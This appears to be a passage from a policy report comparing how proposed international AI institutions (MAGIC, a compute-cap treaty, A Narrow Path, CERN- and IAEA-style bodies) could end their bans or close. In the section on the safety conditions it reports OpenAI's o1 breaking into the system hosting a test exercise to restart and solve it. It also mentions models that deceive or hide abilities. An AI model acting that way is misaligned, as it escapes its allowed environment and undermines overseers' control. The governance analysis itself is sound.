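CERN's rule would be poorly suited to the models an AI laboratory would leave behind. Members can divide money in proportion to their contributions, but a model's weights are a file that anyone holding it can copy. If every member received one, closing the laboratory would spread its most dangerous product to all of them. If the host state ran the liquidation, its officials would have custody of the models while the other members debated what to do with them. A better clause might require the members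 to delete some models and place others under joint control, much as the Security Council did with UNMOVIC's archive, and to name the custodian in advance.

In an essay on the CERN model, the London foreign-policy institute Chatham House notes that nobody has settled what the laboratory would be for. Some supporters want it to build frontier systems. Others want it to study the safety of systems built by companies, which would make it dependent on those companies for access. Chatham House points out that safety is partly a question of values, and that some risks appear only when people use a system for a particular purpose. A laboratory can't finish that kind of work the way it can finish building a collider. The essay calls for more research on realistic objectives and warns that the institution might prove "too expensive, too cumbersome, or simply unnecessary". It doesn't discuss how members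 would close the institution if that happened.

### An inspectorate for AI

The best-known call for an AI inspectorate is *Governance of superintelligence*, a short OpenAI post from May 2023. In it, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligence. Any project above a certain level of capability, or of resources such as computing power, would answer to an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, and restrict deployment. They also suggested that governments might merge the leading efforts into one project, or agree to limit how fast the frontier could advance each year. All of these are continuing powers, including the limit on yearly growth, which somebody would have to enforce every year. Altman was still using the IAEA comparison at the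 AI summit in India in early 2026.

Later in 2023, *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, by Lewis Ho and ten co-authors including Brundage, separated the jobs that people were bundling together. It describes a commission to build scientific consensus, an organization to set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, a collaborative to develop AI and widen access to it, and a joint project for safety research. A research project can end when it delivers its results, and a programme to widen access can close once access is common, but standards need revising for as long as the technology changes. Governments that put all four jobs in one agency would find it hard to end any of them, because the standards work would always justify keeping the rest.

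A conference approved the IAEA's *Statute* (1956) on 23 October 1956, and it came into force on 29 July 1957. The IAEA's published contents list shows that one of its 23 articles is titled "Amendments and withdrawals", but none is titled dissolution or termination. An agency copied from the IAEA might therefore lack such an article too.

Article XVIII of the IAEA Statute, which East Germany's law gazette reprinted in English in *gesetzblatt gbl ddr teil 2 1974 seite 309* (1974), scheduled a single discussion of whether to hold a general review, at the fifth annual conference after the Statute took effect. This was a weaker requirement than the NPT's, which obliged its parties to decide how long the treaty would last.

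The IAEA otherwise changes through amendments to its statute, which bind every member once two-thirds of those voting at the General Conference approve them and two-thirds of all members ratify them. A state that can't accept an amendment may leave. In 1957, the US Congress passed a provision, still in the *2018 US Code*, for an "orderly termination" of American participation if the Senate rejects an amendment. The IAEA continued inspecting other countries after North Korea left in 1994.

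Under this report's rule, end conditions count as specified in the CERN Convention, sketched in the IAEA Statute because of its review clause, and undefined in the two plans for an AI laboratory.

| Question | CFG's laboratory | Brundage's collaboration | CERN Convention | IAEA Statute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Undefined: terms apply only to programmes | Undefined: the last step is open-ended | Specified: fewer than five members, or agreement | Specified for one review; no article titled dissolution |
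| Evidence | Undefined | Undefined for the end; the security step has a test | Specified: the list of members | Undefined |
| Verifier | Undefined: expert boards audit the work, not the case for closing | Undefined | Specified: anyone can count the members | Undefined |
| Decider | Sketched: major decisions need a weighted supermajority | Undefined | Specified: nobody below five members, otherwise the members together | Sketched: two-thirds majorities for amendments |
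| What follows | Sketched: Europe can rent out the chips | Sketched: wide access to models; the institution's fate is open | Specified: the host state liquidates, members share the surplus | Sketched: amendments bind all members |
| Default | Undefined in the text; a Joint Undertaking may lapse by law | Undefined | Specified: CERN continues | Undefined in the text; in practice the agency continues |

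### Whether the laboratory is a distraction

By 2026 some campaigners for binding international "red lines" on AI were arguing that the laboratory idea takes attention away from the inspectorate. They say the version with real political support, a new European laboratory, would trail the leading companies by two or three generations of models and so do little for safety. The version they think would help most is a pause combined with a merger of the leading companies into one project, but they don't expect rival chief executives to agree to it. A joint centre for safety research would be easier to arrange, but they think the world lacks enforcement and political will, not research. They want governments to agree on the red lines first and build the inspectorate afterwards, and they note that the EU passed its AI Act before officials had worked out every technical threshold.

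Juijn and colleagues reply in the CFG reports that a developer can ignore the European market and still produce a model that criminals use to attack European targets. Regulation is also slow. By their count, seven years separate the first drafting of the AI Act from the date when some of its rules for high-risk systems would apply. The EU has since postponed those rules to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Juijn and colleagues add that companies mostly copy one another's methods, so a public laboratory could try neglected approaches to safety, which an inspector cannot order a company to invent.

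Brundage defends the idea differently, arguing that a single project far ahead of its rivals could slow down when safety required it. This is a strong argument for the merged laboratory, but not for a European newcomer, which would have no lead. The critics seem right on that point. Their case is weaker on research, since inspectors need agreed ways to measure danger, and so would anyone deciding when a restriction could end. A laboratory might develop these measures. The merged laboratory is also the version that most needs an end condition, particularly if governments gave it a legal monopoly, as they would under the proposed Multinational AGI Consortium.

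Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposes creating both institutions. *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024), the Future of Life Institute's summary of a grant to him, describes an International AI Agency that would monitor how countries use computing power. Only countries that made a verifiable commitment to safe practices could import large numbers of AI chips. A CERN for AI would carry out frontier training runs in one facility and share the resulting models under the agency's supervision.

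Each institution would then depend on the other, so the order in which they closed would matter. If the laboratory closed first while the import rules remained, nobody would have an approved place to train a frontier model, and the result would be a moratorium that no government had voted for. If the agency closed first, the laboratory would be sharing powerful models without supervision just as other countries became free to stockpile chips. A treaty would need to provide for both cases. The one-paragraph summary doesn't specify how long either body would last.

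### Permanent inspectors and temporary limits

Few governments mind that the IAEA is permanent, largely because it has little say over what they build. A country that wants another reactor needs money, a supplier and its own regulator's approval, but not a licence from the IAEA. The agency then checks what happens to the nuclear material, and if inspectors find a breach, its board can refer the matter to the Security Council. If such an inspectorate outlived its purpose, it would waste some money and inconvenience plant managers.

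Belfield's agency would have more power than that, because a country that failed to qualify couldn't get the chips. An agency that approved individual training runs, like the one in MIRI's draft treaty, would have even more. A developer that needs permission can't proceed if the agency fails to reach a decision, and if the agency's power has no end date, that prohibition has no end date either.

The agency's reach could also grow without anyone voting to extend it. Suppose a treaty required permission for any training run above a fixed number of operations, and a run of that size cost $100 million when the treaty began. If the price of computation halved every two and a half years, the same run would cost about $400,000 after twenty years, which a university department could afford. The agency, created to watch a handful of companies, would then be licensing thousands of ordinary projects.

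Whether that would be a mistake depends on what makes a model dangerous. Brundage distinguishes between absolute capability and capability relative to everyone else's. If the worry is that one actor will get far ahead, the threshold should rise as the field advances, so that the agency no longer covers most developers. But he suspects that some abilities, such as designing new biological weapons, are risky however strong other people's AI is. In that case, cheap training runs are more alarming than expensive ones because more people can carry them out, and the case for permanent control gets stronger over time. Better defences, such as physical protection against pathogens, might still weaken that case. If a treaty didn't specify which danger it was meant to prevent, later governments couldn't tell whether to relax it.

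A state that wants to cheat can wait out a fixed expiry date, but governments can let restrictions expire while inspections continue. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran limited uranium enrichment for ten to fifteen years and gave the IAEA extra monitoring powers for up to 25, while the agency's ordinary inspections had no end date. Some sanctions were due to end after eight years, or sooner if the IAEA concluded that all of Iran's nuclear material was in peaceful use. The IAEA never reached that conclusion. When the eight years ended in October 2023, Britain, France and Germany kept their sanctions, saying that Iran had broken the limits. The deal proved unstable, as the United States left in 2018 and UN sanctions returned in 2025. Even so, its drafters found a way to tie the end of sanctions to an inspectors' finding, with a fixed date as a fallback.

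An AI treaty could keep its inspectors and chip register indefinitely but let the power to refuse training runs expire every five years unless members renewed it. Supporters of a strict ban would object that one failed vote could set off a rush to train. The drafters could reduce that danger by requiring that, even after the power expired, the agency be notified and inspectors admitted before each large run. The agency would still know where the chips were, and members would have some warning if they needed to restore the power.

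## The Multinational AGI Consortium and its companion treaty

The Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) would be the only laboratory in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its member states would ban anyone else from doing so. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed it in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, in the weeks before Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit that November. Andrea Miotti, then head of governance and strategy at the AI company Conjecture, also wrote a policy paper that builds on the proposal and, with Akash Wasil, a draft treaty to enforce the ban. Of the three texts, only the treaty has a clause about lifting the ban.

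Ian Hogarth, an investor who soon afterwards became chair of the British government's AI taskforce, described a forerunner of the idea in April 2023. His Financial Times essay, which Today in the Markets reposted, called it "The Island". Experts would try to build what he called God-like AI in a sealed facility, and all other attempts would be illegal. Once a system was provably safe, it could be sold "off-island". Hogarth offered this as a thought experiment, but it includes a partial handover from the facility to the market.

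### The ban outside the laboratory

Under the MAGIC proposal, member states would order cloud-computing companies to block any training run above a set size, which Hausenloy and colleagues suggest should be 10^24 operations. Members would check one another's enforcement, keep a directory of AI chips, and restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. Narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans or detect fraud, would still be allowed.

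They expect the threshold to fall as algorithms improve. If algorithms improve threefold each year, the rate MIRI's researchers cite for their own draft, the consortium would have to lower the threshold from 10^24 operations to about 4 × 10^22 after three years and to 10^21 after a little over six. One Nvidia H100, a chip companies were buying in 2023, can perform 10^21 operations in about a month, so a ban that at first affected only a handful of companies would then cover anyone who could rent a single chip for that long.

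Hausenloy and colleagues concede that a compute threshold "may become unviable" as advanced models get smaller and cheaper. The ban might then end because nobody could enforce it, whether or not anyone had shown the technology was safe.

### The gates inside it

The consortium would start with models about as capable as the largest of the day (the paper's example is GPT-4) and try to make equally capable versions that were provably safe. If it succeeded, it would slowly build more capable models. If it couldn't prove a model safe, it would stop building until there was new evidence or a breakthrough.

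The consortium would separately vet its research before sharing it with other scientists, including those in member countries. Hausenloy and colleagues give a good reason for this. Suppose the consortium found a way to get GPT-4's abilities from a much smaller model, which might be easier to control. Anyone who learned the method could apply it to the largest models available and get something far more powerful.

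Under the proposal, the first products are expected to come from narrow scientific systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes. The consortium would share these products with all members after checking that they were safe to release. It would move on to powerful general-purpose systems only after automating research in narrow fields, and only if its systems were safe enough. This order is hard to reconcile with the plan to start from GPT-4, which is already a general-purpose model.

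Passing any of these gates lets the consortium build a more capable model or release a result, and failing one makes it wait. The paper has no clause on dissolving the consortium, ending its monopoly or lifting the ban on everyone else. It also doesn't specify what counts as a proof of safety or who would accept one.

The consortium paper describes an institution without drafting its charter, and it sets aside both political feasibility and the legal rules needed to enforce the ban. It does specify that scientists would work in separate compartments, under background checks and "lifestyle monitoring", and could go to prison for disclosing secrets. Non-compete clauses would stop them from doing similar work after they left. If members closed the consortium, the people who best understood its models might be unable to work on them anywhere else, or to tell a successor body what they knew.

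The same secrecy would make it hard for outsiders to check any claim that the danger had passed. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project to show that secrecy is possible. The project had about 130,000 people at its peak, and they say its nature stayed hidden from 1942 to 1946. But President Truman announced the bomb in August 1945, and Soviet spies had known about it for years. Hausenloy and colleagues don't mention that Congress later transferred the project's powers to a civilian commission.

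The Montreal Protocol on gases that damage the ozone layer, another of the cited precedents, would have been more useful for this purpose. If its parties can't reach consensus, a qualified majority can tighten the limits on gases already covered, and the decision binds all of them. Expert panels report to the parties at least every four years. A MAGIC treaty could use similar procedures to raise or lower its threshold.

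### A policy paper with two thresholds

*Taking control* (Miotti, 2023) gives the consortium more power. MAGIC would set two thresholds. Below the lower one, it would leave developers alone. Between the two, companies would have to convince regulators that their systems kept the risk of extinction acceptably low. Above the upper one, only MAGIC could build systems. The paper recommends starting the upper threshold at 10^24, but MAGIC would choose the starting value and decide when to change it.

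The laboratory would therefore set the boundary of its own monopoly. Miotti also reverses the risks of setting the threshold wrongly. He writes that if it is too low, somebody could build AGI outside MAGIC, and that if it is too high, safe work will be delayed. Because the ban covers everything above the threshold, the first risk comes from setting it too high and the second from setting it too low.

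He would, however, allow MAGIC to develop powerful AI once its researchers and world leaders have "compelling affirmative evidence" that they can do so safely. He gives examples of the evidence companies might have to produce for systems between the thresholds, such as a convincing case that a system can't deceive people on its own, or proof that it would cost more than $100,000 to get round its safeguards. An outsider could test the second by paying people to try. But he adds that experts don't yet know how to show affirmative safety. Meeting the condition would also permit only MAGIC to build, and the prohibition would remain for everyone else. In a model statement for governments to adopt, he calls the institution a "long-term solution" that would bring about a stable global equilibrium.

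### The draft treaty, article by article

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) is drafted in legal form, unlike the other two texts. According to its preamble, human-level AI or superintelligence should be created only once "the international community is confident" that it can be controlled and that the necessary governance is in place. So the ban was meant to be temporary, but whether it can end depends on the articles, and a preamble only guides how lawyers read them.

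Article II requires states to forbid anyone to develop, deploy, transfer, possess or use AI systems above a Moratorium Threshold, which starts at 10^24 operations. States must also forbid human-level AI, AGI and superintelligence, however little computation these require. The draft defines AGI as AI with human-level performance on a wide variety of intellectual tasks. This standard is low enough that one state could accuse another of having already met it.

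By common outside estimates, OpenAI used roughly 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, about twenty times the threshold. Since Article II covers possession and use, states would have had to withdraw a product that millions of people were already using. From the ban's first day, governments would have faced pressure to relax it for reasons that had little to do with safety.

Article III requires a conference in Geneva one year after the treaty takes effect, and at least yearly after that, to review the Moratorium Threshold. The drafters again expect the threshold to fall. Article X adds yearly conferences on how the treaty is working, which could presumably be the same meetings. Neither article includes a voting rule or any power to end the treaty.

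Article VI sets out the end condition. The parties promise to negotiate in good faith to create an international agency, which would enforce the treaty, research powerful AI systems and adjust the thresholds. The Moratorium Threshold "may be lifted if the agency acquires compelling evidence" that it can safely build and deploy both human-level AI and superintelligence. "Lifted" could mean removed or raised. If the negotiations failed, there would be no agency to acquire this evidence, and the yearly conferences could only review the threshold.

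Under Article XIII, the treaty takes effect 60 days after a second state ratifies it, and a party may withdraw on six months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. The NPT has a similar withdrawal clause but requires only three months' notice. The treaty might begin with only two parties, and then either could end it by leaving. Members must report large concentrations of chips, but the treaty doesn't limit them, so a state that planned to leave could build large data centres while still a member and start training when the six months were up.

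The draft has no clause on duration or amendment. Under the Vienna Convention's default rules, the treaty would run until all the parties agreed to end it, and an amendment would bind only the states that accepted it.

By the grading rule, the two papers' end conditions count as undefined and the treaty's as sketched.

| Question | Hausenloy and colleagues | Miotti's policy paper | Draft treaty |
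|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Undefined: the gates govern MAGIC's next step | Undefined: the condition lets MAGIC build | Sketched: the agency can safely build and deploy AGI and superintelligence |
| Evidence | Undefined for the end; the gates require proof of safety | Undefined for the end; examples of safety evidence for companies | Undefined: "compelling", with no test |
| Verifier | Undefined | Undefined | Sketched: the agency, judging its own abilities |
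| Decider | Undefined | Undefined for the end; MAGIC sets the threshold | Sketched: apparently the agency, with no voting rule |
| What follows | Undefined for the institution; members share the benefits | Undefined for the institution | Sketched: the threshold may go, while the ban on AGI remains |
| Default | Undefined in the text; without proof, MAGIC stops building | Undefined in the text; without evidence, MAGIC may not build | Undefined in the text; in law the treaty continues |

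### If the consortium proved a general system safe

Suppose MAGIC opens, works for ten years, and trains a general-purpose system that can do most office and research work. Suppose also that independent mathematicians check a proof that the system will stay within set limits and find no mistakes.

Under the original paper, the consortium has now met its condition for proceeding and may start on a more capable system. It may also release the current one if vetting shows that this is safe. Hausenloy and colleagues imagine that member states might then use such systems to automate a large share of economic work, and they want all members to share the profits. Even then, MAGIC would keep its exclusive right to build the next system, and a company that trained its own version would be breaking the law.

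There is a reasonable argument for keeping the ban at that point, since a proof about one system wouldn't cover another that a company trained differently with the same amount of computation. Regulators could approve the proven design for anyone to build, as they certify a type of aircraft, and keep other designs illegal, but none of the three texts provides for this.

Under Miotti's policy paper, the proof would probably count as compelling evidence, so MAGIC could then build powerful systems if world leaders agreed. MAGIC also controls the threshold for companies and could raise it, but would not have to. The only reason he gives for updating the threshold is technical progress, which is a reason to lower it.

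The treaty comes closest to letting everyone else build AGI, but there are three obstacles. Its trigger requires evidence about superintelligence as well as human-level AI, so a proof about this one system wouldn't be enough. Even if the agency had both kinds of evidence, the treaty provides only that the threshold "may" be lifted, and it sets no deadline for a decision. Lifting the threshold would also leave Article II's separate ban on AGI and superintelligence in force, so a state that then let a company build AGI would still be violating the treaty. The state's lawyers could argue that lifting the threshold because of such evidence implied permission, and the preamble would support that argument, but a rival state could point to the plain words of Article II.

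It is also unclear how the agency could get its evidence. The treaty doesn't mention MAGIC and exempts nobody from the ban. Any laboratory the agency ran would be in a member's territory, and that member would have promised to prohibit the systems the agency needed to test. The policy paper avoids this problem by exempting MAGIC.

### Whether to exempt one laboratory

Someone can accept the case for a compute cap and still think it a mistake to exempt MAGIC. The cap is proposed because nobody knows how to build AGI safely, and an international laboratory wouldn't know either. If the cap is so low that exceeding it is surely harmless, countries will want to exceed it for their own projects. If it is high enough that exceeding it might be catastrophic, doing so is too dangerous for MAGIC as well, however good its security. A cap with an exemption may also be harder to defend politically than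 one that applies to everyone. A government might accept that nobody may build something, but resent being told that it is too dangerous for everyone except a particular group of scientists.

Hausenloy and colleagues defend the monopoly by arguing that tests on a finished model come too late, because an advanced system might improve rapidly during training. Someone must therefore monitor training constantly and be able to stop it, which they think requires one tightly controlled facility. They also expect safer designs to be less capable at first and so to lose to unsafe ones in a competitive market. Miotti, in *We Can Prevent AI Disaster Like We Prevented Nuclear Catastrophe*, compares the arrangement to how governments treat research on engineered pathogens, which they ban or confine to high-security laboratories.

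An exempt laboratory would also answer a common objection to pauses. *AI pause will likely backfire* argues that a moratorium would harm safety research by confining it to models no stronger than GPT-4. MAGIC's scientists could study stronger ones. But the MAGIC proposal acknowledges that centralizing safety research could slow it down and that a variety of groups would probably make faster progress. As an alternative to one site, it suggests a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, though this would be somewhat less secure.

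A monopoly addresses the worry about racing. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* likewise lists less racing and more time to deal with misalignment among the benefits of a monopoly, and concentration and abuse of power among the dangers of centralization. But a monopoly doesn't address the worry about the laboratory's own experiments. Although existing capabilities make a fairly safe starting point, each later step goes beyond what anyone has built, and a proof about the last model may not hold for the next. If tests on a finished model come too late, MAGIC would need its proof before training began, and Miotti acknowledges that nobody knows how to produce one.

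Both choices create a problem for an end condition. Without an exempt laboratory, the evidence for lifting the ban would have to come from theory and weaker models, and might take decades longer to gather. With one, the evidence would come from the institution that benefits most from keeping the ban. Miotti's later plan, A Narrow Path, at least includes a period, which *Local detours on a narrow path* gives as 20 years.

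Separating the laboratory from the judges would help. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence*, a later proposal that builds on MAGIC, would concentrate most frontier computing in a few secure facilities but let individual states monitor the work there alongside the organization itself. Hausenloy and colleagues also say that a separate auditing body could complement the consortium. Miotti and Wasil's proposal already included a suitable decision-maker, the yearly Geneva conference. They could have let it vote to lift both of Article II's bans, by a stated majority and after outside experts had examined the agency's evidence.

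## A Narrow Path and its twenty-year ban

Miotti's next plan, A Narrow Path, set a length for the ban. ControlAI, the campaigning nonprofit he founded and directs, published it in October 2024. It proposes policies to stop anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years, and it has three phases. In Phase 0, Safety, countries immediately pass laws and take other measures. In Phase 1, Stability, they set up international institutions to keep those measures from collapsing under rivalry between states or the efforts of rogue developers. In Phase 2, Flourishing, scientists work out how to build transformative AI, meaning AI that could remake the economy and much of science, while keeping it under human control.

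ControlAI uses the 20-year figure to describe how strong the Phase 0 measures should be. If countries carry them out correctly, the measures should hold for 20 years. Some readers have described Phase 0 as a 20-year moratorium, but the figure is closer to the design life of a bridge than to a sunset clause.

### Where the figure comes from

Miotti explained the twenty-year figure in a podcast interview from the same month, the Future of Life Institute's *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. He called it "a forcing function". He said that people who write policy often settle for vague ideas that might help a little, and that having a number makes them check whether the whole package would stop superintelligence for that long.

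Miotti also defended the 20 years as a rough estimate of the time needed. He argued that governments are slow, new sciences take decades, and people usually underestimate how long large projects will take. He said people who know how institutions are built tend to find 20 years too short, though he thought the work could take less if everything went quickly. He agreed when the interviewer, Gus Docker, suggested that in principle the ban should last as long as the problems take to solve, and that the 20 years give people something to rally around.

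On this account, the twenty-year figure is a planning target rather than a legal term. It also leaves a margin over ControlAI's forecast that superintelligence could arrive within three to 15 years. Miotti took the lower number from a blog post by Sam Altman. The upper number allows for the possibility that the current method of building ever larger models will run into trouble.

### The four safety conditions

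Phase 0 has four conditions. There must be no AIs that improve other AIs, no AIs that can break out of their environment, and no "unbounded" AIs. Governments must also limit the general intelligence of AI systems so that none becomes superhuman at general tasks.

To keep the first rule narrow, ControlAI coined the term "found systems" for AIs, such as ChatGPT, that developers obtain by mathematical optimization instead of writing them line by line. The rule would forbid using one found system to improve another. Miotti's example of a clear violation is GPT-4 helping considerably to develop GPT-5. People could still improve AIs themselves, Nvidia could still design chips with AI, and developers could still have an AI transcribe their meetings. Courts would decide borderline cases.

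One critic argued that this rule prevents few dangers that the other conditions miss, and that it would be either too unpopular to pass or too weak to matter. ControlAI replied that its definition leaves most software alone. Another reader answered that it covers nearly every useful AI system. Both points seem right, because found systems are a small share of the world's software but are what the leading laboratories work with every day. OpenAI and Anthropic were already using their models to speed up their engineers in 2024, as Miotti acknowledged. They do so far more now, so they would lose more under the rule than when ControlAI wrote it.

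Miotti's example of breaking out is OpenAI's o1 model. In a test reported in September 2024, o1 was given a hacking exercise that wasn't working. It got into the system hosting the exercise, started a fresh copy and solved that one. The model never left OpenAI's server, and Miotti conceded that people dispute whether this counts as breaking out. He wants outside inspectors to decide such cases.

*A Narrow Path* calls an AI unbounded if its developer can't tell in advance what it will and won't be able to do. A network that only finds tumours in medical scans is easily shown to be bounded. A general-purpose system could also qualify as bounded if its developer showed that it lacked each dangerous ability, for instance because it had learned no chemistry.

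To meet the fourth condition, governments would license developers, limit the computation used in training, and cap the total computing power of any one data centre. The cap determines what nuclear inspectors call the breakout time, which is how long a cheat would need to finish a forbidden job. For AI, this is the number of operations in the training run divided by the number the data centre can perform per second. If the cap were 10^19 operations per second and the forbidden run took 10^27 operations (illustrative figures), a cheat would need 10^8 seconds, or a little over three years, which would probably be long enough for inspectors to notice.

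Better algorithms shorten that time. If they improve threefold a year, the rate MIRI's researchers cite, then after five years the cheat would need less than five days. After 20 years, the computation needed would have fallen by a factor of 3^20, or about 3.5 billion. The pace may well not last that long, especially if governments stop AIs from improving AIs, but anyone doing the check that Miotti recommends would have to estimate how much algorithms would improve.

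An early reader who had written a rival plan thought the main weakness of A Narrow Path was that watching large data centres does little to stop people from finding better algorithms. Miotti told the Future of Life Institute that computing power is only a proxy for what ControlAI wants to limit. ControlAI would therefore also test AIs against human remote workers. An AI that outperformed them would count as over the compute threshold, however little computation its developer had used. An outsider could run this test, but the test can only bring more systems under the ban.

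### The joint laboratory

Phase 1 has its own conditions: dangerous systems must not spread, an international structure must exist, states must be able to verify one another's promises, and countries must gain something by joining. An International AI Safety Commission, modelled on the IAEA, would track computing power and check that each country was enforcing the safety conditions. A joint laboratory, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD), would do more advanced research than private companies could, under the kind of security governments use for military secrets. It would share the results with member countries after proving them safe.

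GUARD has a more modest purpose than its forerunner, MAGIC, the exclusive laboratory that Miotti had promoted a year earlier. Miotti describes GUARD as an outlet for countries that might otherwise race ahead alone and develop superintelligence, by accident or on purpose. It would produce controllable tools, such as an AlphaFold-like system for most of chemistry and biology.

Docker asked whether a country like Nigeria would ever see these benefits, given that a discovery in biology can also help someone make a weapon. Miotti accepted that people could still misuse AI after scientists had learned to control it. He said GUARD would release some results only to the governments of member countries, and the commission's monitoring would have to be very strong. The restrictions therefore protect against both loss of control and misuse. Solving the control problem would remove the first danger,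 but a controllable AI that can design pathogens would still need guarding, perhaps indefinitely.

A commenter on the plan suggested that GUARD sell shares and subscriptions to win over the industry and get through the dangerous period faster. This might work, but GUARD would then have investors who stood to lose money if its members closed it.

The phases also overlap, although they are numbered in sequence. GUARD belongs to Phase 1 and may release only what it has proved safe, but the science needed for such proofs belongs to Phase 2. Miotti says the move to Phase 2 comes when humanity is out of immediate danger, the international system is stable and there is a way to stop rogue developers. Inspectors could check parts of this, such as whether every large data centre is registered. Stability is harder to check, because a treaty that has held for six years could still fail after the next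 election.

### Year 21 and year 8

If the laws took effect on 1 January 2027, year 21 would begin on 1 January 2047. If scientists still couldn't predict what a new model would be able to do, Miotti's reasoning implies that the ban should continue, because he thinks it is too dangerous to build superintelligence before people know how to control it. The ban would normally stay in force anyway, since a statute without a sunset clause, like a treaty without a fixed term, continues by default. But people could place less confidence in the measures from then on, because ControlAI designed them to work for twenty years.

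The laws might also end much earlier, regardless of the state of the science. Twenty years include five American presidential elections, and a new majority in Congress could repeal a ban with the president's signature. Phase 1 is supposed to protect against this with a treaty, since a government that leaves a treaty faces consequences. But a country could spend years under national laws alone before a treaty was ready.

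If the science were ready in year 8, two of the four safety conditions would become easier to meet without any change in the law. A developer could comply with the rule on unbounded AIs by showing the limits of a general-purpose system, and with the rule on breaking out by showing that the system can't break out. But the cap on general intelligence and the ban on AIs improving AIs don't depend on what a developer can prove, so governments would have to vote to change them.

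The ban on superintelligence itself would probably remain even if the plan succeeded completely, since Miotti defines the goal of Phase 2 as "transformative AI, not super intelligence". Yet he also told Docker that the world can't risk superintelligence "until we know how to control it", which implies that the ban could end at some point. A legislator could read the plan as a case for either a temporary or a permanent ban. AI 2040 is clearer on this because, as Rodriguez and Cox describe it, superintelligence arrives in 2040.

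### Measuring intelligence

The science that Phase 2 calls for is the best candidate for an end condition that can be checked. Miotti argues that nobody has a theory of intelligence or even a unit for measuring it, so people can't tell whether an AI is at the level of a cat, a dog or a person. He compares this to the early study of temperature, when people put one hand in cold water and the other in hot and noted the difference.

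Developers do have scaling laws, which are observed relationships between the computation used in training and a model's performance. Developers can use them to predict roughly that a larger model will be better overall, but not at what size it will write software as well as a professional or start to persuade people. With a mature science, Miotti says, people could find the level at which intelligence becomes dangerous, apply a safety factor as bridge builders do, and stop below that level.

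He would begin by giving AIs and remote workers the same jobs and recording where the AIs fail. He wants economists and the government institutes that test AI to build these measures, because most benchmarks only compare one AI with another and developers soon learn to beat them. He also thinks reporting that an AI has passed an IQ test isn't enough. A Narrow Path had cited a 2023 article, whose author put ChatGPT's IQ at 155, as evidence that AI can rival humanity. A reader who checked the plan's sources objected that the article didn't support that claim.

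Outsiders could test this science by checking whether its predictions came true. Suppose GUARD published 200 predictions about a model before training it, each a range that it was 90% sure would contain the result. If the science were sound, about 180 results should fall inside their ranges. If the predictions were also independent of one another, there would be only about a 1% chance of fewer than 170 doing so. The examiners would have to limit the width of the ranges, because a wide enough range would contain any result. Governments could then require GUARD to pass this test on, say, five models in a row, each larger than the last, before they lifted the cap.

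A test like that would be far more definite than "compelling evidence", the standard in Miotti's earlier treaty. But it could miss a dangerous ability that nobody had thought to include among the 200, or one that the model hid. Success on five models wouldn't guarantee success on the sixth, which might be the first that people couldn't control. Predicting what a system can do doesn't show that people can control it, so the examiners would need separate evidence about control.

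GUARD's scientists would know the most about such results, but they would be judging their own work, as the agency would under the earlier treaty. The commission would be better placed to judge, though the same governments would run both bodies. The examination would probably be most convincing if testing institutes in rival countries ran it separately, so that a pass required Chinese and American experts to reach the same result. Even after a pass, governments might keep the ban because of the danger of misuse.

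### The campaign after 2024

In 2025, ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* turned A Narrow Path into a campaign that anyone could join. Campaigners are to design policies against superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it, then inform everyone who matters in a democracy, including lawmakers, civil servants and journalists, and persuade them to take a stance.

The policies are close to those of Phase 0. Countries would ban the deliberate development of superintelligence, prohibit precursors such as automated AI research and hacking, and license advanced AI development. Before running an AI, companies would have to show that it won't use forbidden capabilities. Countries would act at home first and then build pressure for a treaty. ControlAI reports that more than 20 British parliamentarians, over a third of those it had briefed, backed the campaign in a pilot lasting less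 than three months.

The Direct Institutional Plan names A Narrow Path as its groundwork but doesn't mention the 20 years, the phases or any end date. Its aim is to "prevent the development of artificial superintelligence and keep humanity in control", which has no natural end point. ControlAI probably left these details out for practical reasons, since a short demand is easier to present to a busy politician and Phase 2 is a long way off.

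The ban is still central to the campaign in 2026. In April, ControlAI was asking visitors to its campaign page *What is AI Extinction Risk?* to help restrict the key capabilities that make superintelligence possible. In June, Miotti (2026) argued in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity.

A Narrow Path counts as sketched under the grading rule. Miotti describes a state of the world in which the work would be finished, but the measurements needed to confirm it don't exist yet. The Direct Institutional Plan counts as undefined.

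| Question | A Narrow Path, as Miotti explains it | Direct Institutional Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Sketched: people know how to control AI and the international system is stable | Undefined |
| Evidence | Sketched: developers can predict a system's abilities before building it | Undefined for the end; companies must show that each AI is safe to run |
| Verifier | Sketched: outside inspectors and a commission check the safety conditions | Undefined |
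| Decider | Sketched: by implication, the governments that made the rules | Undefined |
| What follows | Sketched: members share transformative AI, and superintelligence probably stays banned | Undefined |
| Default | Sketched: the ban should last until the problem is solved | Undefined in the text; in law a ban normally continues |

Dropping the twenty-year figure makes it harder to answer an objection Docker put to Miotti, that some people would rather risk superintelligence than accept institutions that control what everyone on Earth may build. Miotti replied that people are also forbidden to build nuclear weapons in their backyards, and few call that tyranny. He added that if powerful AI spread to every household, only much heavier surveillance could keep people safe, so controlling a few large data centres now would protect privacy later.

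That is a fair defence of having controls, but someone who fears permanent ones would also want to know when they might end. A partial answer would be to keep the ban for at least 20 years, and then until scientists can do certain specified things. ControlAI has drafted bills for Britain and the United States, and those bills are the place for legislators to include a review date or a test for lifting the ban if they want one.

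## Public calls for a pause or a prohibition

Tens of thousands of people have signed the best-known demands about advanced AI, which are even shorter than ControlAI's. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American nonprofit, organized the two largest, and the signatories of each give their end condition in about a sentence.

### Asking for time

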